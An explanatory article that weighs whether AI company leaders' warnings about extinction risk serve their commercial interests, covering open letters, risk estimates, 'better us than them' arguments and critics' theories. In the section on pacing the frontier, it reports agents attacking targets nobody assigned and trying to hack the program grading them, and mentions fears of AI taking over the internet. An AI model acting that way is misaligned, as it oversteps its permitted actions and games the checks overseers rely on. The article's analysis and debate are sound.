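# Do AI developers' warnings about AI serve their own interests?

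## What AI developers say about the dangers of their own products

Since 2023, the heads of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence have publicly said more than once that the technology could lead to human extinction, while continuing to build it. Critics think the warnings help sell the product or steer regulation, while defenders think the executives mean what they say and that saying it is bad for business. Both sides rely on a fairly small body of documents: two open letters from the spring of 2023, scattered estimates of the risk from interviews and posts, and a few long essays by two chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

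The usual name for the danger is existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A world in which everyone survives but lives under machines that nobody can overrule or switch off would count as such a loss. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

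To people outside these companies, it seems odd to warn about a technology while building it. In a September 2026 column, *Behind the Curtain*, Axios imagined that Americans who hear that future AI could be vastly more powerful would naturally reply, "Then why are you racing to build it?" The executives spend a good part of their essays answering that question.

### Who is speaking

The speakers are few, and most are very rich. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, put Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion, a larger share of the American economy than John D. Rockefeller held in the Gilded Age. Altman had recently joined Forbes' list of billionaires when he gave the talk that Stanford eCorner published as *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). Amodei and his co-founders own part of Anthropic, which could be worth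 $2 trillion when it sells shares to the public, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*; they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company. All four stand to gain if AI does well, but they would also die if the worst of the warnings came true.

### Two open letters

Altman talked about the dangers of AI before his company had released any products. At a conference in 2015, he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime, though he may have been joking. On a podcast in 2023, he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Capital Brief cites both remarks in *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*.

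He set out a more considered position in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Some people in the field think the risks are fictitious, he wrote, but OpenAI was "going to operate as if these risks are existential". He added that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models.

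A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter dated 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* quoted Altman's passage and replied: "We agree. That point is now." It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. No frontier developer paused. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Musk and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The institute has since listed 31,810 signatories.

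The other letter, the *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside such risks as pandemics and nuclear war. This time leaders of the frontier developers signed, including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and two senior executives of Microsoft. Many other signatories did not run AI companies, among them Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center said that it had verified signatories by email or personal contact, and noted that the leaders of Meta had not signed.

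Signatories of the first letter endorsed a specific action, with a threshold and a length of time, whereas a signatory of the second could favor a worldwide halt, a treaty, or more money for their own laboratory. The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept the second letter to one short sentence, because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and a succinct text would show how many shared that concern. It did show this, but it tells us very little about what the executives who signed it thought anyone should do.

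### Putting a number on it

Since then the warnings have often come as percentages. A person's p(doom), or probability of doom, is their estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Axios reports that Musk has put the risk as high as 20% and Hinton at 10% to 20%. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), backed a colleague's resignation post and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave no number but said he expects that if people build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without better alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it".

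These figures measure different things. Hubinger's is for extinction by a deadline, while Amodei's covers anything that goes very badly, with no deadline. The figures can also become less accurate when they are retold. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later changes it to "by 2030".

Her main objection, that the figures aren't based on data, is a good one. A weather forecaster can check a 10% forecast against hundreds of earlier days, but nobody has a record of earlier superintelligences. So a p(doom) is somebody's level of worry expressed as a number, and people inside a lab can use it as shorthand for not knowing. The figures are still useful, since almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane or a drug, as Axios remarked.

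### "Better us than them"

If the danger is anywhere near that large, the obvious response is to stop. Altman and Amodei both consider stopping and reject it. Altman gives the outline of a case against it and Amodei the full version, and the two are close enough to set down as one argument, which people often shorten to "better us than them":

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
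2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on who builds it, and how.
3. This company is more careful than those who would take its place.
4. So the world is safer with this company at the front than without it.

Developers who warn about AI justify building it mainly by arguing that it will come regardless. Altman wrote in 2023 that he did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". A year later, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei wrote that the basic development of the technology "seems inevitable" because powerful market forces drive it. In January 2026 he went further, arguing that the recipe for AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself once there is enough data and computing power, and that its creation "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He called the idea of stopping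 the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

He treats AI's arrival as inevitable, but not disaster. In the 2024 essay he wrote that the risks "are not predetermined", and in 2026 he called the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling. His argument depends on this distinction, because a careful builder could change nothing if the outcome were already fixed, and people could choose not to build AI if its arrival were not.

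The rivals that AI developers warn about are partly other companies, but more often authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian governments "would simply keep going". Altman had already named an autocratic regime with a decisive lead as a danger on a par with a misaligned superintelligence. In 2024 Amodei proposed a foreign policy based on this concern, which he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined its side.

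Altman and Amodei give different reasons why careful people should lead AI development. Altman says that OpenAI releases weaker systems first so that society can adjust, and that its researchers need strong models to study: "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves well and prospers leads its rivals to copy it. Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they lose recruits if they do not match its practices. He tells new employees who came because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

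A careful company makes its own systems less dangerous and may improve its rivals' habits. By competing, it also brings dangerous systems closer and leaves everybody less time to prepare for them. Whether building is justified depends on which effect is larger, and neither man compares them in figures. Amodei acknowledges the second effect, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but judges that Anthropic's record validates the strategy overall. His evidence is mostly what he has seen from inside the company: the recruits, and occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead.

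The claim to be the careful one is further weakened because every company can make it. If three firms each believe they are the responsible party, all three join the race, and their prediction that somebody will build the technology anyway comes true partly because they believed it. That does not make the prediction wrong. Once several well-funded rivals exist, a single firm that withdraws may change little, but the companies that cite the race as a given also make up that race.

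### The remedy: research and some coordination

As alternatives to stopping, Altman's 2023 essay proposed new alignment techniques, using AI to help people check the work of other AI, independent audits, and coordination between developers "to slow down at critical junctures". Much of this was left for the future. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the essay to a statement from an oil company that has no plans to stop pumping oil but intends to do an amazing job on the climate at some indefinite later point. The pause letter made much the same complaint.

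Amodei's remedies in January 2026 were also modest. He wanted limited rules while evidence accumulated, and export controls on chips, which would give democracies a lead they could "spend" on building more carefully. This allowed for what he called a slight moderation in pace. But eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and gave two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI had been doing a growing part of the work of building the next AI, known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack into the program that graded their performance. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

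Amodei did not think the people who signed the 2023 call for a pause had been right all along. He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who wanted a pause in training so that safety research could catch up. It is a weaker reply to people who wanted time for laws and institutions, which are slow to build whatever the models can do. Amodei now says that more time would also allow public deliberation.

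*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Altman wrote in a post, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the wider technology industry had split over the idea within days.

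The plan they were agreeing to has three steps. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can verify its promises. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, so part of what Altman had said would happen "at some point" was already happening at one company. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training, and that a coordinated version would come "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". In November he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

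Within a year, Amodei had abandoned one part of the inevitability claim, while the other part still stood. In January he called a substantial slowdown untenable. By September he said a slowdown of some kind was necessary, and rival chief executives agreed within hours, though agreeing in a post is much easier than slowing down. Amodei would say that the facts had changed. But his reversal suggests that "untenable" described what companies and governments were willing to do at the time, and they can change their minds.

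### What the essays bring forward and what they leave behind

Most of the dangers described in these essays are in the future. Amodei asks his readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" around 2027 and to assess it as a national security adviser would. He then sorts the risks into five kinds: the AI's own aims, its use by terrorists, its use by a dictator or a rogue company to seize power, economic disruption, and unforeseen side effects. His remedies include better training methods, better tests and fewer chips for rivals. In another 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving tree Treebeard and writes that AI "is advancing at a lightning pace". He doesn't mention who is advancing it in that sentence, whereas in the September essay "we" improve the models and can slow down.

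Amodei addresses jobs and wealth, which critics often say such writing ignores. He expects AI to disrupt half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, warns of personal fortunes in the trillions, and writes that the people at the front of the boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". He proposes better data on the job market, persuading business customers to do more with the same staff, finding new roles for displaced employees, philanthropy, and progressive taxes, perhaps on AI companies in particular. These measures would move money after AI has generated it, but they would not give workers a say in what the systems do or change who owns them. Altman says less about these subjects. His essay mentions job displacement, the cap OpenAI then had on investors' returns, and the non-profit board that then had power over the company. He wanted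 the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared", but did not include ownership.

Both men discuss not building AI, but nearly always as a permanent, worldwide halt, which is the easiest version to refute. They also accept that a developer might hold back a particular model that looks unsafe. Neither says much about the many options in between, such as a society declining some kinds of AI system, or some uses of them, for reasons other than catastrophe.

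### Three other ways to describe the same technology

Other camps start from that space or deny that it exists. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three of them, using one manifesto-like text from each. For the existential-risk camp, it uses a problem statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt the development of superintelligence. For the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible and with as little regulation as possible, it uses a text by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. For critical scholars, who study the harms that AI does now, such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of labour, it uses a text by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The paper examines what future each text describes, whom it favours, what part science plays and how much room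 it leaves for human choice. The table summarises some of the findings and adds the developers' essays in the last row.

| Camp | What AI will bring | Who should steer it | Not building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk (MIRI) | Human disempowerment or extinction, unless governments step in | Governments, through a global "off switch" | A halt or strict limits, worldwide |
| Accelerationist (Andreessen) | Abundance, with AI as an "intelligence multiplier" | Entrepreneurs and markets | A harm in itself, because it means stagnation |
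| Critical (DAIR) | More of today's inequality, unless communities redirect it | The people whom the technology affects | A principled choice in its own right |
| Frontier developers (Altman, Amodei) | Enormous benefits and a real chance of catastrophe | Careful companies, together with democratic governments | Unworkable as a general policy, possible for one unsafe model |

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared only one text per camp and call their result a snapshot, but it does show that the developers fit poorly in the camp where the press usually puts them. They share MIRI's fear of losing control of AI, but MIRI wants an off switch and complains that the labs are not approaching the problem "in an effective and serious way". Altman and Amodei sound closer to Andreessen on AI's benefits and on the hopelessness of stopping its development, though Andreessen treats talk of existential risk as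 harmful to progress.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also found that each of the three camps describes the future as settled unless people adopt its solution, whether that future is extinction, prosperity through free markets or deeper injustice. The researchers worry that this narrows the choices governments think they have, though they did not trace how these ideas reach policymakers. The developers' essays make the same kind of argument, with careful companies as the solution.

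Only DAIR makes refusal central. Its researchers treat deciding not to build something as a normal outcome of asking the people it would affect. Amodei also allows for refusal, writing in November 2026 that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". He leaves that judgement to the company, and Karpf (2026) disagrees with him on this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But he replies that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes those incentives, and that an industry racing for customers and capital should not set its own pace.

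## The charge of self-interest and how it could be tested

Other critics extend Karpf's distrust of the industry's commercial motives to the warnings themselves. They say developers warn about AI, or warn more loudly than they otherwise would, because the warnings benefit them (the self-interest charge).

The charge of self-interest covers two rather different accusations. One is that executives are lying: they think the danger is nonsense and talk about it for money. The other, more ordinary accusation is that they believe in the danger but bring it up more often because that helps the company. Evidence that executives aren't lying often doesn't show that they aren't exaggerating, and critics and defenders tend to address whichever accusation is easier for them.

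People also confuse three questions: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether it benefits AI companies, and whether it is true. Any combination of answers is possible. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, list ways that talk of existential risk benefits a technology company. It makes the company's products look powerful, shapes regulation in its favour, attracts recruits and encourages investment. They think this happens whatever the speaker intends, so well-meaning academics can promote corporate interests without knowing it. Companies would get the same benefits if the danger were real.

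### Danger as an advertisement

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour quotes this definition in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The term fits critics who accept a company's boasts and then worry about them. A Vice podcast extended it to talk of AI doom, which it described as what people tell you "when they're selling something". When a chief executive gives the warning, both the boast and the criticism come from the company.

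According to the charge, when an executive says that a future system could overpower humanity, listeners infer that the company must be close to building something extraordinarily capable. Customers then expect today's version to handle ordinary work easily, and investors expect the company to be worth a fortune. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, but summarizes it fairly as the claim that AI smart enough to kill all humans must be smart enough for your business workflow. In the autumn of 2026, Serazio (2026) made the accusation in Fortune, in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, and Marx (2026) added in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories about rogue AI agents generate press and impress investors.

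Most companies would never advertise a product by warning that it is dangerous. In *Dear AI Companies* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick report about its fear that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport uses the comparison to show how absurd the AI companies' publicity is, which he calls "doom trolling". The comparison also shows that a warning can work as advertising only if the danger comes from what makes the product useful. Ford would lose sales because a tendency to catch fire has nothing to do with a truck's usefulness. An AI that could outwit its makers is frightening, but customers would pay for the same ability.

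So a warning can advertise an AI product only if the danger comes from the product's competence. A warning that chatbots invent facts or leak customer records would put buyers off. If developers warn mainly to sell, we would expect them to warn more about dangers that make their products look capable than about embarrassing ones, and to warn most when they have something to sell.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

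Alexander thinks the most popular version of the charge is about regulatory capture, in which firms steer regulation towards their own interests. Much of the thinking behind this version goes back to the economist Bruce Yandle, who joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and occasionally feared that he would get rid of some.

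*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this with the laws that shut bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support them because the laws close their competitors for a day. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) expands the theory, arguing that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups. The Baptists supply a moral case that politicians can use in public, and they monitor enforcement. The bootleggers supply money and care more about a rule's details than its purpose, because the details determine who loses business.

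Yandle's favourite example from the 1970s was the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because the law took away much of cleaner western coal's advantage. Yandle drew some clues from such cases that bootleggers are at work: stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for existing firms, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result.

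*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) applies the theory to AI. Its Baptists truly believe in existential risk ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). Its bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (Confino, 2023) quotes him as saying that big companies want "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody could do business without "fleets of lawyers". Andreessen's firm declined to say which companies he meant.

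A warning could lead to a cartel in roughly the following way. Executives' warnings alarm the public, and lawmakers respond by looking for rules. Because they have little expertise, they turn to the firms they want to regulate. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* locates the danger of capture at this step. The firms then suggest licences, tests and audits that a large company can afford but a newcomer can't. Every step except the last could happen with everyone acting in good faith. Anyone can check the last step by looking for Yandle's clues in what companies have asked for.

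AI doesn't fit the theory perfectly, because Yandle's bootleggers usually stay out of sight and let others make the moral case, whereas the heads of AI companies make it themselves. But Yandle wrote that after the Kyoto climate agreement of 1997, bootleggers began to appear "in Baptist costumes", as when American corn growers defended an ethanol subsidy as a remedy for global warming.

The theory also leaves open whether drinking is harmful. The Baptists may be right that it is even if the bootleggers profit, and Andreessen accepts that the Baptists are sometimes right. He has his own financial stake, since his firm invests in start-ups. Confino noted that he also sat on the board of Meta, which was giving its AI models away and would have been hurt by a law against doing so. If a financial stake is a reason to discount the executives who want regulation, it is also a reason to discount Andreessen.

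### Changing the subject

Many critics on the left worry less about cartels than about talk of extinction drawing attention away from the harms AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and false information. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the press's obsession with doomsday a misdirection from what he considers a deadlier fact, that American regulators no longer function.

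Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making, has made the case for this that draws most on history. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) starts with a meeting of American cigarette executives in New York in December 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking kills, they decided to call for more research, and other industries copied them. Even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a new strategy of drawing attention to a possible future harm so that the present ones look small.

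His evidence is mostly about timing. An American government document on AI risk from 2016 and a European one from 2021 did not mention societal collapse. The two open letters appeared in the spring of 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

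This shows that the idea reached the top of European politics quickly, alongside an argument for voluntary rules. It is weaker evidence of a strategy, because the pause letter came from a non-profit, ChatGPT had just drawn politicians' attention to AI, and the EU adopted the Act in 2024 anyway. Kayser-Bril does not insist that there was a plot either, and thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

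Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction argument from articles and interviews so that they could examine it one premise at a time:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - (a) it increases hype and investment;
   - (b) technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
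   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - (d) political leaders aim their legislation at possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts premises 1 and 2 has to accept 3. Each part of premise 1 makes two empirical claims, that something is happening and that talk of extinction is causing it. Premise 2 also depends on an empirical question, though it looks more like a definition. Researchers can test on actual readers whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another.

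Swoboda and colleagues find the causal claims the weakest. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in the debate, as they were in debates about tobacco and energy, but in those they usually played down the risks. As for (c), whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator in 2024 that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from reporting safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted those risks discussed. On (d), the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. The researchers conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a regulator who cares most about bias might spend money on cleaning up training data,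 which would do little against a system that escapes control.

The paper's evidence is a handful of cases, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, and it is better evidence that the causal claims were unproven than that they were false. One author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper also reconstructs an argument about the effects of talking about extinction. Since a company could distract people without trying to, or try and fail, that argument would support the charge of self-interest only with another premise, that companies talk about extinction because it distracts people.

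### Status, staff and capital

A broader version of the charge, which doesn't depend on a customer, a rival or a scandal, is that bold predictions about AI feed a cycle of hype and investment. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how predictions about a technology help to produce its future. A bold prediction attracts money and talented people, which makes the prediction more credible and attracts more of both. The people who have joined then have a reason to keep making such predictions. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, described the current investment in AI as both requiring hype and causing it. Predictions of doom can feed this cycle as well as predictions of plenty, provided that they make the work sound important.

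Developers who warn that their technology is dangerous also imply that their work is important, and importance is a reward in itself. Andreessen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb and publicly regretted it, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." The reward can also be practical. Amodei describes new employees who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, which is evidence that a reputation for taking the danger seriously helps a company recruit.

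In his Jacobin essay, Seymour makes the version of the charge that is hardest to refute, because he does not accuse anybody of lying. He writes that he does not doubt the good faith of Evan Hubinger or of Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation post Hubinger backed. In his view, the fear serves commercial interests when people feel it sincerely. "The risk is the justification," he writes, both for building AI and for the vast share of society's resources that this takes. He is describing the "better us than them" argument, which he thinks mainly serves to bring in funding.

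Seymour also argues that the danger is a fantasy. He says a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that people who fear a misaligned superintelligence mistake a regularity in a machine's behaviour for a desire that could cause new behaviour. But a machine does not need desires to do harm. The OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had given them, whether or not they wanted anything. Seymour's account of how the fear benefits developers does not depend on the danger being a fantasy.

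### A devil in their own image

In 2017 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang offered a different kind of explanation, about why the imagined AI has the character it does. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) takes up Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang replied that things that pursue a single goal without remorse or insight already exist, and "we just call them corporations" (quoted in *Ted Chiang on the similarities*, 2017). He said the capitalists of Silicon Valley had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon, 2017).

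Some economists were unimpressed, and one called the essay an incoherent mess in *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017). Alexander replied more fully in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies resemble imagined superintelligences, since both pursue a target and ignore whatever it leaves out, but he denied that this resemblance is evidence about whether superintelligence is possible. He pointed out that fusion power plants resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power will never work. He also objected that the fear began with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, not in Silicon Valley, and that technology tycoons took it up later. This last objection also applies to *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026), which describes extinction by AI as a story that the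 industry itself imposed.

Alexander is right about the logic. Chiang's comparison could even support the fear, because if people have trouble restraining companies, which consist of people, they may have more trouble restraining a machine. The essay works better as a criticism of the people who are afraid. Chiang asks why they can imagine a strawberry-picker that destroys the world to meet its target but don't see that the description also fits companies.

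### The opposite hypothesis

Commercial interest could just as well make companies understate the danger. Fear leads the public to call for laws and customers to buy something else, and evidence that a company knew about a risk helps anyone who later sues it. Tobacco companies reasoned this way for decades. If AI companies do too, their public warnings are less alarming than what their executives believe.

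The journalist Garrison Lovely reasoned that if the warnings served the technology industry, its richest members would be the loudest. Lovely (2024) checked this against what technology executives say in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* and found the reverse. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and among the leaders of companies that size, only Musk had said explicitly that AI threatens human existence. Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. According to a book Lovely cites, Mark Zuckerberg asked Musk in 2014 to tone down his warnings because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

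Lovely also noticed that founders who had once warned freely became more optimistic as their companies grew. By November 2023 Altman was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." Lovely attributed this to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allowed that the founders might have changed their minds. Amodei's 2026 essays don't fit the pattern well. They became more alarming while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when a company under such pressure should be most reassuring. Perhaps alarming statements had begun to benefit the company, or perhaps Amodei was more worried by what he saw that summer than by how investors would react.

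The two hypotheses can both be true, because a company can exaggerate one danger and hide another. Warning that AI could one day end the world makes the whole industry look important and commits nobody to anything. Admitting that a newly released model helps people break into banks could lead to a lawsuit. A self-interested company might well emphasize the general danger and say little about the risks of its own product.

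Alexander, writing two years after Lovely, thinks that advertising, distraction and regulatory capture are all "clearly false" as explanations. He cites a survey of researchers to argue that experts who work for no AI company are as worried as those who do. He adds that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". Swoboda and colleagues give a reason for this last claim: a company that tells governments its product may kill everyone should expect more regulation, including of what it sells now.

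These are good replies to the claim that companies invented the danger. If Amodei was discussing it in 2013, as Alexander shows, he can't have made it up to sell a product that appeared a decade later. The replies are weaker against the claim that companies emphasize the danger more when it suits them, since a person can hold a belief for years and still choose when to mention it. They barely answer Seymour, because he accepts that the belief is old and sincere.

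### How an interest can shape a belief

Money can influence what people say without making anyone lie, through motivated reasoning, in which people examine unwelcome conclusions closely and accept welcome ones with less scrutiny. The head of an AI company would certainly welcome the conclusions that AI is the most important technology in history and that the world is safer if their company builds it. It is less clear that they would welcome the conclusion that AI may kill everyone. If motivated reasoning is at work in the executives' essays, it probably affects the case for building AI more than the warning, so the place to look for it is each company's claim to be the careful one.

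Selection may matter more. People who think advanced AI is a fantasy rarely start companies to build it, and people who think it will almost certainly kill everyone rarely join them, or they resign. Those who remain mostly believe that the technology is immensely powerful and dangerous, and that people like them can manage it. Each of them may have reached this view honestly, but a company made up of such people would give the same warnings whether or not they were right.

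Lovely quotes an employee who says the worry inside the companies is "usually quite a genuine concern." That answers the charge of lying, but it doesn't show that the concern is well founded.

### What a motive shows

Having a motive to make a claim does not make the claim false. In 2018, Alexander gave the example that Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming and some people in Hollywood have behaved appallingly, but neither fact affects the climate. Andreessen calls some of his opponents venal but admits that "it isn't sufficient" to impugn their motives and that their arguments need an answer. Lovely, who takes the opposite side, agrees that conflicts of interest alone do not discredit anyone.

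Testimony carries less weight when the speaker stands to gain from it. If a surgeon who is paid per operation recommends one, the patient may need it, but the recommendation is weaker evidence than the same advice from a surgeon on a salary. The remedy is to check the evidence directly, in this case the patient's scan. This is harder with AI, because many outsiders can't judge the technical arguments and the companies hold much of the evidence. So people ask whom to trust instead, which makes motives central to the argument again.

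Newport thinks the moral question can be settled without knowing the companies' motive. If they believe their warnings, he writes, they should stop building and do all they can to stop the others. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. The second point is hard to dispute, but the first assumes that "better us than them" is wrong, and a sincere executive would reject that assumption.

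### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when a passenger tells a taxi driver the address. When their interests may differ, it does little to show what the speaker believes, because anyone could say it. A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. A billion-dollar sacrifice proves little about a company's beliefs if the publicity would earn it two billion, because a company without those beliefs would profit from the sacrifice too.

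An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that an executive is sincere, meaning that he believes his warnings, or strategic, meaning that he doesn't and warns because it pays. Bayes' theorem says how new evidence should change this view:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if sincere ÷ probability of the evidence if strategic)

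| What the listener observes | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Ratio | Chance that he is sincere (was 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He warns of extinction | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |
| He withholds a finished model at a heavy loss | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% |
| He does not withhold it | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 42% |
| He withholds it, and withholding is good publicity | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 60% |

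Sincere and strategic executives would both give the warning, so even a hundred such warnings would not help a listener tell them apart. An act that loses the company money, such as withholding a model, should make the listener much more confident that an executive is sincere. Its absence should lower that confidence only a little, since most sincere executives would not have done it. If withholding a model attracts admiring headlines, strategic executives will do it too, and it becomes much weaker evidence of sincerity.

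An AI executive's warning can be sincere and still be weak evidence that AI is dangerous. Suppose a listener who thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious becomes certain that the executive is sincere. Suppose also that, because of who becomes an AI executive, 90% of them would sincerely fear AI if the danger were serious and 60% would if it weren't. The executive's fear is then 1.5 times as likely if the danger is serious, which raises the listener's estimate from 10% to 14%. If the warning came instead from a researcher with no stake, in a group where 80% would be afraid if the danger were serious and 20% if it weren't, the ratio would be 4 and the estimate would rise from 10% to 31%. A second frightened researcher would add less than the first, because researchers read the same papers and talk to one another.

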